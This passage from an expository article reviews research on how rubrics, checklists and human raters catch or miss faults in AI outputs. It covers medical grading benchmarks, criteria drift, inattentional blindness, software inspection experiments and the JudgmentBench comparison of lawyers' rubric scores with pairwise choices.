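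The rubrics did much better on some errors than on others. The table compares the reviewers' opinions of several error types with the HealthBench results.

| Error | Reviews saying it could change diagnosis or management | Ties | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 100% | 23.6% | 0.846 |
| Wrong treatment | 94.4% | 34.0% | 0.774 |
| Missed contraindication | 94.4% | 38.7% | 0.761 |
| Omitted step or safeguard | 94.4% | 55.8% | 0.615 |
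| Wrong dose | 100% | 68.5% | 0.541 |
| Wrong threshold | 100% | 71.9% | 0.518 |
| Invented evidence | 50.0% | 65.6% | 0.516 |

Each percentage in the second column comes from only 18 reviews, so small differences there mean little. But the contrast between under-triage and wrong doses is hard to dismiss. Every reviewer thought both kinds of error could matter, yet the rubrics usually caught one and missed the other.

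Written criteria likely miss some failures because their authors can predict what an answer needs but not every error it might contain. A physician who reads a question about chest pain knows the answer must send the patient to a hospital and can write that down, but can't list every wrong number that might appear in an answer nobody has written yet. An answer may also mention a drug, study or second diagnosis that the physician had no reason to expect. Wrong doses are an obvious concern in medical advice, yet a particular wrong dose is still a novel failure if the rubric has no item on dosing.

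The exact figures should be treated with caution. Nobody verified that the original answers were free of errors, and a tie might even be the right result when a reviewer thought an error made no difference to the patient. Planted errors are also more isolated than natural ones. A model that gets a dose wrong on its own may also get other facts about the drug wrong, and its answer might then fail another criterion. But the problem persisted with answers from a much weaker model, where 39.3% of pairs still tied.

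AI models did all the scoring, GPT-4.1 on two of the benchmarks and GPT-5.4 on HealthBench Professional, so the study tests whether the criteria can register an error, not whether people would notice it. When Farrow and colleagues had two other models grade a similar set of HealthBench pairs, the share of ties ranged from 42.0% to 59.9% across the three graders, but a tie was the most common result for each. A human rater who kept strictly to the criteria would be limited by the same gaps. One who departed from them might catch the wrong dose, or might overlook even the errors the rubric covers.

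### More specific criteria

In the HealthBench results, criteria written for a specific question separated the original and altered answers better than criteria shared between questions, with a paired AUROC of 0.61 against 0.54, so these failures are not a reason to make rubrics vaguer.

Farrow and colleagues looked for the reason in a separate experiment with MedHallu, a collection of medical questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible false one. An automated method wrote about 29 criteria for each question, most of them about specific facts. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, these rubrics reached a paired AUROC of 0.792 on the hardest pairs. Removing the criteria that checked facts lowered the AUROC to 0.662 and raised ties from 3.6% to 39%. Criteria about clarity, tone or completeness were much less effective at exposing false answers.

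This test was unusually favorable because the method that wrote the criteria had access to the research abstract from which the correct answer came. The abstract indicated roughly which facts would matter, and a simple program that compared each answer with it did almost as well as the rubrics. In ordinary evaluation, the person writing the rubric has no such document.

More criteria don't help unless they are the right ones. Farrow and colleagues found that adding irrelevant criteria to the HealthBench rubrics did not make the rubrics better at separating the answers, as the tie argument predicts.

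An intermediate approach is to name a type of error rather than a particular error. For example, a rubric can include a criterion that covers any wrong dose instead of listing the correct dose of one drug. When Farrow and colleagues turned their 13 error types into criteria, the grader detected 90.6% of the invented evidence, 86.4% of the cases of over-triage (sending someone to emergency care unnecessarily) and 61.8% of the wrong treatments. Grading with the original rubrics had missed almost all of the invented evidence.

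However, the grader also reported errors that weren't there. It often flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended. The test also favored the grader, because the researchers told it to look for exactly the types of error they had planted. Lists like this are useful because many faults recur, and even a wrong dose that nobody foresaw belongs to a known type. They don't protect against a fault of an unknown type, such as a chatbot imitating its user's voice before anyone had seen one do it.

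### Criteria that change during grading

Rubric authors who can't foresee every fault can read some outputs first. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people's criteria change when they read outputs, and called this criteria drift.

The nine participants were software engineers, machine learning scientists and others who had built products with language models. Each saw 100 tweets and the output for each from GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. The model's task was to pick out up to three well-known people or things from the tweet and describe each in a sentence, without treating hashtags as names. Participants had up to 40 minutes to build a set of automatic checks for these outputs. The researchers' tool, EvalGen, suggested criteria that participants could edit or replace. Participants also marked outputs as good or bad,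 and EvalGen chose the checks that best matched their marks. They thought aloud as they worked.

Criteria drifted in two ways. Some participants wanted to add a criterion after seeing a kind of bad output they hadn't considered, and some reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two participants began by marking an output as bad if any item the model extracted was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Five of the nine participants showed both kinds of drift.

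The rule about hashtags shows that a criterion can seem clear until someone applies it. If a tweet contains "#Nike", the model might list "#Nike", list "Nike" or leave the company out. One participant objected only to the symbol. Another didn't want the company listed at all, but realized this only after grading several outputs. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said a third, who was also unsure about hashtags.

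Shankar and colleagues describe this as a catch-22: people need criteria to grade outputs, but they need to grade outputs to find out what their criteria are. They also doubt that more time would have settled the criteria. Some of the changes were responses to this particular model's behavior, so a new model might lead people to revise criteria that had seemed settled. The study was small, and although it shows that people changed their minds and the reasons they gave, it did not measure whether the revised criteria were better.

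### Criteria written before and after seeing outputs

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) examined how evaluators' criteria change after they read AI answers. The study recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had received nutrition advice or tutoring. Each participant worked through three tasks from their field, such as advising a woman with Crohn's disease or explaining quadratic equations. They wrote criteria after reading only the request to the AI, then read three AI answers and revised or added to their list. Five AI models went through the same two steps.

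Before seeing any output, dietitians wrote limits for added sugar and minimums for protein, and teachers specified which solution methods a hint should mention. Reading the answers still prompted both these experts and lay people to add criteria about missing or faulty content. After one answer recommended diets that a dietitian considered potentially harmful, she added that a response "should not include paleo diet; should not include carb cycling". Lay people more often asked for information they would need in order to act, such as a calorie threshold.

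The AI models seldom did this. They mostly wrote criteria about what was already in the answers, and sometimes contradicted the experts. One model's criterion required the response to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, a measure of how quickly food raises blood sugar, while a dietitian wanted the term left out. The models dated from 2024 and had simple prompts, so newer ones with better instructions might do more. But a developer who shows a model some outputs and asks it to improve a rubric should check that its criteria address what those outputs lack.

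The outputs also drew people's attention to things other than errors. Before seeing any answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether the output was easy to understand. Afterwards, they wrote an average of 4.2 each, while their new criteria about asking the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. The answers had changed what they were thinking about, though they hadn't necessarily abandoned their earlier criteria. Experts, lay people and AI models also wrote more similar criteria after reading the answers, often favoring the headings, lists and encouraging tone they had just seen.

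### Learning from a sample or fitting it

Szymanski and colleagues ask whether changes of this kind are true criteria drift or something closer to overfitting, where a machine learning model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. When a participant relaxes "all proper nouns" to "most", an observer may not be able to tell whether the participant realized that the original rule was unreasonable or simply grew used to the model's mistakes.

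One way to test whether the revised criteria are better would be to apply the old and new versions to outputs that played no part in the revision, and have independent experts judge which version catches more real faults. Neither Shankar and colleagues nor Szymanski and colleagues did this. The available evidence shows that reading outputs helps people find missing criteria, but not how many of those criteria are worth keeping.

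*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. It contains 1,147 pairs of AI responses, and its human annotators wrote a rubric for each pair from the instruction alone, without seeing either response, so that features of a particular response wouldn't influence the criteria. AI judges picked the response that people preferred about 27 percentage points more often with the human rubrics than with rubrics they wrote themselves. The annotators could also anticipate requirements that the user hadn't stated, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

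But the comparison was between human and AI authors, so it doesn't show that people write better rubrics when they can't see the responses. Two annotators also wrote criteria independently, and a senior reviewer kept only those with consensus, so a fault that only one annotator had foreseen might have been left out. Zhang and colleagues tested some of the finished rubrics on other model responses to check that the criteria could tell good work from bad, so they didn't rely entirely on the instruction.

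RubricCraft automates the search for missing criteria. AI models attempt a task, another model compares the attempts, and any important difference that the rubric does not cover becomes a candidate for a new criterion. Hasanbeig and colleagues tried this on 259 spreadsheet tasks, using attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5. The comparisons led to changes in 29 rubrics. On the 27 of those tasks where the researchers could measure coverage, the share of required corrections that the rubrics covered rose from 38.5% to 48.6%. AI reviewers audited 19 of the changes and judged 11 helpful, 4 harmful and 4 neutral.

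Some of the harm came from rubrics that had come to accept a mistake all three models made. This is a simple form of overfitting, and the method is prone to it because it relies on differences between answers. If every attempt at the sales workbook had used pasted numbers, comparing them would not have revealed the problem. A person who knows how spreadsheets are used might still have objected, just as the dietitian might have objected to a harmful diet that all three answers recommended.

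As a compromise, Szymanski and colleagues suggest that experts write criteria before they see any output and return later to look for errors and omissions. Keeping the first version would at least let an evaluator see which standards had been lowered and ask why. The researchers haven't tested this workflow.

### Adding an item for anything else

The simplest remedy is to end the rubric with an open item, such as "the output has any other serious problem", and give it a large negative weight. In principle this avoids the tie argument, because the grader can mark the item for any fault, but the grader then has to recognize faults that the written criteria don't describe.

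Suppose the listed criteria give two matched answers the same score, so that only the open item can separate them. Let $q$ be the chance that the grader flags the answer with the error, and $f$ the chance that the grader flags the sound one. The probability that the sound answer wins, minus the probability that it loses, is $q - f$, which gives

$$\text{paired AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{q - f}{2}$$

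A grader who flags 80% of the faulty answers and 30% of the sound ones scores 0.75. A grader who can't tell faulty answers from sound ones flags both equally often and scores 0.5, the same as if the open item weren't there. A grader who objects to nearly everything scores no higher than that.

Farrow and colleagues didn't test an open item by itself, but their MedHallu experiment comes close. One of their rubrics applied the same 12 generic criteria to every question, including that the answer contain no factual errors. Three AI graders of different ability used both this rubric and the one with specific facts.

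| Grader | Generic rubric, all pairs | Generic rubric, hardest pairs | Specific rubric, all pairs | Specific rubric, hardest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.583 | 0.397 | 0.785 | 0.736 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.649 | 0.500 | 0.817 | 0.767 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.794 | 0.641 | 0.826 | 0.792 |

With the generic rubric, the results depended heavily on which model did the grading. GPT-4.1 had enough medical knowledge to use a general instruction to look for errors well, while the smallest model was only slightly better than chance. On the hardest pairs, the smallest model favored the false answer more often than the true one. The false answers tended to sound confident, which may have raised their scores on criteria such as relevance and completeness. The specific rubric made the three graders' results much more similar because it supplied facts the weaker ones lacked. All three graders are older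 models, and the best current ones would probably do better with the generic rubric. The same should hold for people, although this experiment didn't include any.

In the blood-pressure example, an open item would help a physician but not a crowdworker who liked the reply, so an evaluator who adds one also has to think about who will fill it in.

Open items are likely to reduce agreement too. On HealthBench's question-specific criteria, GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.752, but on the generic criteria their kappa was only 0.310. A company that judges its guideline by agreement would be tempted to delete the items that let evaluators report unlisted faults. It could instead keep open items out of the score and have someone look again at any output flagged under them. Szymanski and colleagues noticed that some participants deliberately left criteria broad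 to mark points that needed discussion.

Graders can also look things up. Farrow and colleagues took 380 HealthBench pairs on which the rubric had tied and had a model split each answer into claims and search the web for evidence on each one. The model selected the planted error for checking in 88.7% of cases and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught roughly three-quarters of the errors the rubric had missed. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Someone would have to check all of those flags, and some may have been correct, since nobody had verified the original answers.

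The AI graders in these experiments judged each criterion in a separate request, so the length of the list couldn't affect their judgments. A human grader usually reaches the open item after working through all the others, and may by then have stopped looking for anything else.

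## What people overlook when told what to look for

A human rater can fail to report an unlisted fault for two reasons: they don't see it, or they see it and leave it out. If $s$ is the chance that a rater sees the fault, and $r$ is the chance that a rater who has seen it reports it, then

$$P(\text{reported}) = s \times r$$

Suppose raters read 100 outputs, each with one fault that isn't on the checklist, and report 20 of those faults. They may have noticed 25 and left out 5, or noticed 80 and left out 60, and the ratings would look the same. But the company has to change how the raters read if they missed most of the faults, or what they believe they may report if they noticed most of them.

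Most experiments on what people fail to see involve searching pictures, so applying their findings to people who read AI outputs takes some care.

### Missing something in plain view

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain sight because one's attention is on another task. In a 1999 experiment, many people counting the passes in a ball game failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit. In a similar experiment in 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans of the lungs for nodules, small growths that can be cancerous, and put a picture of a gorilla in one of the scans. Each radiologist went through five sets of images, according to the 2024 review *Inattentional blindness in medicine*. Twenty of the 24 didn't report the gorilla, although it was 48 times the size of an average nodule.

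The researchers asked the radiologists directly whether they had seen a gorilla, so those who said no probably failed to notice it and weren't just reluctant to mention something silly. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked straight at it.

Radiologists have no reason to look for a gorilla, so it is an odd substitute for a medical finding. But some other radiology experiments in the review used unexpected findings that would matter to a patient, such as a large breast mass. In the ball game, the effect disappears if people know to watch for a gorilla as well. This is a good reason to add known faults to a guideline, but doing so doesn't help people notice faults that nobody knew to include.

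In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) tested whether the same thing happens when people read text. They gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports and 12 minutes to describe any abnormalities, grade their seriousness and suggest next steps. One report contained a sentence that didn't belong. For 46 of the physicians, it was a normal eye examination result in the middle of a description of the bones. For the other 44, it was a line from the television show *Doctor Who* that warned the reader not to blink.

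Only 21.7% of the physicians marked or mentioned the eye examination, compared with 75% for the television line. Senior physicians noted the inserted sentence more often than trainees (60.7% versus 43.3%), but the difference could be due to chance. In a pilot test, people who knew that the reports contained an inserted sentence found it easily.

The eye examination is the more useful comparison for AI outputs because a language model's mistakes usually fit the surrounding text. But the sentence was harmless, and Kates and colleagues accept that some physicians may have noticed it but not thought it worth mentioning. The 21.7% is therefore an estimate of $s \times r$, and the share who saw the sentence could have been higher.

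Reading also differs from searching a scan because a reader may need specific knowledge to recognize an error. Anyone who notices the gorilla knows it shouldn't be there, but a rater can read a wrong drug dose attentively and not realize it's wrong, because it looks just like a correct one. Directing the rater's attention to the right sentence would fix inattentional blindness but wouldn't supply the missing knowledge.

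### When faults are rare

People also miss more targets when targets seldom appear. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search pictures somewhat like baggage scans. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

People may have seen some of the targets they failed to report. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) had 20 young adults look for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Each picture disappeared as soon as the person answered. Half of the participants could press a key during the next picture to reverse their last answer. The table shows the share of tools that participants missed.

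| Pictures with a tool | No way to correct | With correction, first answers | With correction, final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

When tools were rarest, people who could correct themselves correctly reported 73% of the tools at first and 90% after corrections. They must have seen most of the tools they first missed, and pressed "absent" out of habit before they could stop themselves. In the notation above, $s$ was about 0.90 and $r$ for the first answer was about 0.73/0.90, or 0.81. Letting raters reopen a recent verdict is an easy way to catch errors like these.

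Later research makes the effect look harder to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. Only one helped people find more rare targets, but it also led to more false alarms. It mixed in short bursts of pictures in which targets were common, and told people whether their answers in these bursts were right. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people from the general public and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. A correction key wouldn't help someone who wasn't paying attention when the target appeared.

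These tasks are much faster than most rating. Fleck and Mitroff's participants took less than three seconds per picture, while radiologists, by their account, typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. They doubted that the effect was important in radiology, and cited a 2003 laboratory study in which rarity had no significant effect on how accurately readers detected disease. But *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that in a later comparison by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, specialists missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, and only 12% of the same cancers in a test where it was common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) adds airport screeners and drivers to the groups that rarity affects. So slower work and expertise don't clearly protect people, and a rater who is timed on each task may be more like a baggage screener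 than a radiologist.

If the effect carries over to AI outputs, it will get worse as models improve, because a rater who has passed 200 sound answers in a row has less reason to expect a fault in the next one.

Raters may miss even a fault that is on their list. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes results from a baggage-scanning game in which players were supposed to look for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Raters using a long guideline may similarly stop looking for a listed fault that they almost never encounter.

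### Specific and loosely defined targets

When a guideline ends with an open item, raters have to search for specific and open-ended things at once. *How did I miss that?* reports laboratory experiments on similar searches. In one of them, 12 people searched for both specific objects and anything that belonged to certain categories. When half of the targets were category targets, people missed 23% of the category targets and 9% of the specific ones. When only a fifth were category targets, people missed 37.5% of the category targets and 5% of the specific ones. The gap closed only when category targets were four times as common as specific ones.

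These findings are a concern for evaluators who rely on open items. Faults are listed because they recur, so an unlisted fault is usually rarer and less well defined, and people missed the most under those conditions.

Gold items might keep raters alert, as the bursts of common targets did, but they could also make the problem worse. If all the gold items contain listed faults, those faults become still more common relative to the others, and raters may focus on them even more. Gold items with a wide variety of faults, including some that the guideline doesn't describe, would avoid this. Nobody in these experiments was rating AI outputs, so these effects on raters are predictions.

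A second reader is another option. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases into breast screening didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. But two people may still notice the same things, particularly if they work from the same instructions.

### Seeing a fault and leaving it out

An incidental finding is something a radiologist notices while looking for something else, such as a lung nodule on a scan for pneumonia. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* explains that the profession generally expects radiologists to report these findings. Radiologists train to detect them and may have search strategies for them. There is still debate about which ones to report, because many turn out to need no action and can cause worry and unnecessary care, but a radiologist who leaves out a finding that proves important may face a malpractice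 suit.

Strict gold items and forms with only yes-or-no boxes often give raters of AI outputs different incentives. A rater who sees something odd may also reasonably assume that the company already knows about it or that someone else is responsible for it.

The physicians in the experiment by Kates and colleagues had a form with room for comments, and many of those who spotted the sentence underlined it, circled it or copied it out. One wrote "most concerning is the non-sequitur buried in the comments". Another wrote "ha, ha, ha" in the margin and drew a smiley face. Only one said they would contact the radiology department about it. Most of these reactions would probably have gone unrecorded on a form that had only boxes for severity and next steps.

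An evaluator can partly separate $s$ from $r$ by asking raters afterwards whether they noticed anything they didn't record, as Drew and colleagues did with the gorilla. The same question would improve an experiment on guidelines for AI outputs. Researchers could randomly assign raters to a short or a detailed guideline, plant faults that neither mentions, and compare both what the raters recorded and what they say they saw. Some raters would claim to have noticed a fault only after being told about it, so the researchers would also need to ask about faults they hadn't planted.

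### Copying the examples

Examples are the most concrete part of a guideline, and people tend to stay close to them. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined the instructions for 14 datasets used to test how well models understood language. Crowdworkers had written the questions after reading a description of the task and a few sample questions. For each dataset, Parmar and colleagues found the most common wording in the samples and counted how often it appeared in the workers' questions.

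On average, 72.7% of the sample questions in the instructions shared one pattern, and 60.5% of the questions workers wrote repeated it. For one set of questions about how long events last, all three samples contained "how long", as did 87.6% of the workers' questions. In another dataset, Quoref, about 36% of the samples began with wording such as "What is the name", and so did about 59% of the workers' questions.

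Some of this overlap would have happened anyway, since "how long" is an obvious way to ask about duration. To check, Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students write questions for these two tasks from instructions with or without the samples.

| Task | Usual pattern, with samples | Usual pattern, without samples | Different patterns, with samples | Different patterns, without samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
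| How long events last | 68% | 38% | 4 | 10 |
| Quoref | 32% | 8% | 5 | 9 |

The exact figures are unreliable with so few participants, but in both tasks there was more repetition and less variety when people had seen samples. More samples didn't necessarily help. In five of the datasets, workers used the pattern even more often than it appeared in the instructions, although those instructions included relatively many samples.

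The repetition affected the tests. When Parmar and colleagues trained the language model T5-base only on Quoref questions with the usual pattern, it scored 85.9 on new questions of that kind and 66 on the rest. A larger version scored 92.1 and 81.1. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the larger one's smaller gap suggests that the problem would be milder today. But a test made mostly of one kind of question would still be a misleading measure of how a model handles the others.

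These people were writing questions, not rating answers, so the study is most relevant to red-teamers and to experts who write test prompts. Raters given an example of a fault could similarly look for faults that resemble it. But repeating a phrase when asked to invent something is different from overlooking an error on the page, and the study doesn't show that examples would also make raters overlook errors. Parmar and colleagues recommend giving each worker a different random selection from a growing pool of varied examples. An evaluator could do the same with examples of faults. Raters who saw different examples would probably agree less often, but they would be less likely to overlook the same faults.

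### Inspecting documents with and without a checklist

Controlled experiments in software engineering have tested something closer to the choice between a checklist and judgment. Before writing a program, developers often have a team check the document that describes what the program must do for missing, ambiguous or contradictory requirements. Like people who rate model outputs, these reviewers read a text and report what is wrong with it.

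In 1995, Porter, Votta and Basili compared three ways of inspecting software requirements for faults, with 48 graduate students in teams of three. Porter and Votta later repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers and reported the results in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*. The "ad hoc" reviewers had a general list of fault types, such as missing functions and inconsistent information, and otherwise used their own methods. The checklist reviewers also had detailed questions, such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" In the remaining teams, each member followed a different scenario, a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault.

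The teams inspected two documents, one for a system that monitors water levels and one for a car's cruise control. The researchers had found 42 faults in the first document and 26 in the second, none of which they had planted. The table shows the average share of these known faults that the teams reported.

| Reviewers and document | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
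| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

The checklist didn't help either group. Among the students, the difference between checklist and ad hoc teams was small enough to be due to chance. Among the professionals, the ad hoc teams did significantly better, although each average comes from only two inspections.

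The scenario teams had the most detailed instructions and found the most faults. Their improvement could have come from giving each reviewer a procedure to follow or from dividing the work among the team, since the scenarios did both. Three people with the same checklist may mostly find the same faults, while three people with different tasks cover more of the document between them.

In the student experiment, Porter, Votta and Basili found that reviewers who used scenarios were no worse than the others at detecting faults outside their scenarios, even though Porter and Votta estimated that the scenarios addressed only about half of the faults that the checklist covered. This is encouraging for detailed guidelines, since a narrow task didn't seem to stop people from noticing other faults. However, all the reviewers had seen the general list of fault types, so they may have expected faults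 outside their scenarios.

In an independent replication in 1997, Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio found no evidence that scenarios worked better. The replication with professionals came from two of the original researchers, so it doesn't settle the question.

The same experiments recorded faults that a reviewer saw but the team didn't report. After reading alone, each team met to agree on a list. The professionals found new faults in these meetings equal to 5.0% of the known total, but left out 6.7% that a reviewer had already found. The students gained 3.9% and lost 7.2%. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may talk a reviewer out of reporting a fault, or that the reviewer may forget it or be unable to reconstruct it. An evaluation team that discusses its verdicts could lose concerns in the same way, unless it keeps each person's original notes.

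### Testing software with and without a script

Checking a program's behavior is closer to red-teaming, because the tester both chooses the inputs and judges the results. In scripted testing, people write test cases in advance, each with an input and an expected result. In exploratory testing, they decide what to try next as they go.

Itkonen and colleagues compared the two methods in 2007, and Itkonen and Mäntylä (2013), in *Are Test Cases Needed?*, repeated the comparison with new students. In both experiments, software engineering students tested a text editor that contained ordinary defects and others the researchers had added. Every student used both methods, but on different features. Students had up to 90 minutes per testing session in the original experiment and as long as they needed in the replication.

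| | 2007, 79 students | 2013, 51 students |
|---|---|---|
| Defects per student, exploratory | 7.04 | 5.47 |
| Defects per student, scripted | 6.37 | 6.06 |
| Probability of a gap this large by chance | 0.088 | 0.093 |

The two differences went in opposite directions, and neither was statistically significant. In the replication, the students together found 46 different defects, 40 of them by exploring and 44 with scripts. So the scripts had little effect on which defects a large group could find, at least in a familiar kind of program.

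Scripts did increase the number of false reports, which include duplicates, reports that nobody could understand and defects that didn't exist. In the 2007 study, scripted testing led to about twice as many. In the replication, students averaged 2.90 false reports with scripts and 1.84 without, a significant difference. Scripts also took far more time. Students in the replication spent 19.5 hours on scripted testing, 14.1 of them writing the test cases, and 4.6 hours on exploratory testing.

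Itkonen and Mäntylä suggest that time pressure may hurt scripted testing more than unscripted testing, because scripts did relatively better without a time limit. If so, a detailed guideline might be least useful to timed raters, who may not finish it. The evidence is weak, however, because it comes from comparing two differences that could both be due to chance.

The students also wrote their own test cases, so they had already thought about what could go wrong and weren't following someone else's list. The exploratory testers had some direction too, from a short document that gave the features to test, the goals and some guidance on what to look for. The experiment therefore tests planning in advance better than it tests obedience to a rubric. A company deciding how to prepare its red-teamers could reasonably conclude that detailed scripts need a justification other than the number of faults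 found, such as being able to repeat the same test on the next model.

### Checklists as memory aids

People forget steps they know well, especially when they are tired or have done the same task many times. A checklist can remind a rater to open the cited source or check the arithmetic, and a rater who doesn't have to remember these steps may have more attention left for faults that aren't on the list. The inspection experiments don't support this idea, since reviewers with checklists found no more faults than ad hoc reviewers did. But those reviewers had two hours and a single document, and a checklist may be more useful to a rater on their fiftieth output of the day.

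The best-known test of the idea comes from surgery. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges before the patient leaves the operating room. In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported that after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist, the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the rate of inpatient complications fell from 11% to 7%.

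Urbach and colleagues found a much smaller effect in their 2014 study of surgical safety checklists at 101 hospitals in Ontario. After the hospitals adopted the checklists, the rate of death in the hospital or within 30 days of surgery went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

Both studies compared patients before and after hospitals introduced the checklist, without a separate control group, so other changes there could have affected the results. Ontario's hospitals also started with a lower death rate, which left less room for improvement. Some teams may also have ticked the boxes without doing the checks properly. Together, the studies suggest that a checklist can prevent known omissions where they are common, but that handing one out doesn't guarantee any benefit.

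Even a successful surgical checklist differs from a rubric, because the surgical team uses it alongside its own judgment, and a patient's death still counts as a failure when every item was completed. When raters merely follow a checklist, the completed list determines their verdict. A guideline for raters could work more like the surgical checklist if it listed the checks to make and then required a separate overall judgment.

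The surgical checklist also includes questions with no fixed answer. Before the first incision, the surgeon describes any critical or unexpected steps, the anesthesia team raises concerns about the particular patient, and the nurses mention problems with equipment or anything else that worries them. These items require each person to say something that no one could have written into the checklist beforehand. Neither study measured their effect separately from that of the sponge counts and identity checks.

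## Rubric scores compared with overall judgments

The inspection and testing experiments counted the faults people found. Another way to compare checklists with judgment is to give people work of known quality and see which method helps them rank it correctly. Companies need such rankings to decide whether a new model is better than the old one, but ranking outputs well is different from finding their faults.

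### Lawyers using both formats

*JudgmentBench* directly compares rubric scores with overall judgments of AI outputs. The evaluators were 51 practicing lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience (median 10). The 30 tasks came from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, and included summarizing a credit agreement and drafting questions for prospective jurors.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 do each task at three levels of quality by telling it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects, including precision, completeness and willingness to take a position. For each task, a lawyer received one output from each level and either scored all three against a rubric written by legal experts or chose the better output in each of the three possible pairs. The levels gave the researchers an intended ranking of the outputs that didn't depend on either format. The lawyers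 gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 pairwise choices.

| | Choosing between two outputs | Scoring against a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The win rate is the share of pairs in which a lawyer preferred the output from the higher level or gave it more points. A tied score counts as half a win, so random guessing would give a win rate of about 0.5.

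The rank correlation looks at all the lawyers together. The researchers pooled everyone's judgments of a task, ranked the three levels accordingly and compared the result with the intended order. If $d_i$ is the difference between a level's intended rank and its actual rank, Spearman's correlation for three levels without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{3} d_i^2$$

The right order scores 1, an order with two neighboring levels swapped scores 0.5, and the reverse order scores −1. The table gives the average over the 30 tasks.

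### Why the two measures look so different

Choosing between outputs looks modestly better than using a rubric when the two methods are compared by win rate. Pooling makes the gap look much larger in the rank correlation, where choosing between outputs looks almost perfect and the rubric looks nearly useless.

With 30 tasks and three pairs of levels for each, the 1,530 choices come to about 17 per pair. If each choice is independent and has a probability $p$ of favoring the higher level, the probability that most of the 17 favor it is

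$$\sum_{k=9}^{17} \binom{17}{k} p^k (1-p)^{17-k}$$

When $p$ is 0.669, this is about 93%, so a panel of 17 lawyers is usually right even though each lawyer is wrong about a third of the time. In the actual results, the higher level came out ahead in 91% of the comparisons between levels after pooling, close to the calculated 93%.

How often the lawyers agreed is also consistent with the assumption of independence. Two lawyers who each favor the higher level 66.9% of the time, and who choose independently, should agree in about 56% of cases, and the observed figure was 55.3%. The lawyers usually saw different outputs from the same levels, so this figure measures agreement about the levels rather than about particular documents.

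Pooling helped the rubric scores much less. Each level of each task had about 17 rubric scores, but their averages put the higher level ahead only 57% of the time, which could be due to chance. Averaging cancels out errors that differ from lawyer to lawyer, but it can't fix a shortcoming in the rubric that affects everyone who uses it.

To turn choices into a ranking, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each level a strength $\theta$ and assumes that

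$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{e^{\theta_a} + e^{\theta_b}}$$

A difference in strength of 0.70 corresponds to winning about 67% of the time. If "excellent" is that far above "good", and "good" is equally far above "intermediate", the model predicts that "excellent" beats "intermediate" about 80% of the time. These predictions depend only on differences in strength, so the model can rank three answers without showing whether they are all safe or all dangerous.

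Pooling helps ordinary grades too. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of how people and AI models grade legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. One professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 reached 0.96. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of $k$ raters, each with reliability $r$, gives the same result:

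$$r_k = \frac{k r}{1 + (k-1) r} = \frac{17 \times 0.58}{1 + 16 \times 0.58} \approx 0.96$$

The right measure therefore depends on how many people will look at each output. The rank correlation is a rough guide to the results of a benchmark that collects many votes per model. A company that has one expert look at each pair should expect results closer to the win rate, with about a third of the choices going against the intended order.

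### Length, seniority and the supplied rubrics

In *JudgmentBench*, the output intended to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so always picking the longer output would have matched the intended order far more often than the lawyers did. To find out how much length mattered, the researchers had Claude rewrite the weaker output in some pairs so that it was longer than the excellent one. Twelve of the lawyers, who had already judged the original pairs, then judged 300 of the altered ones.

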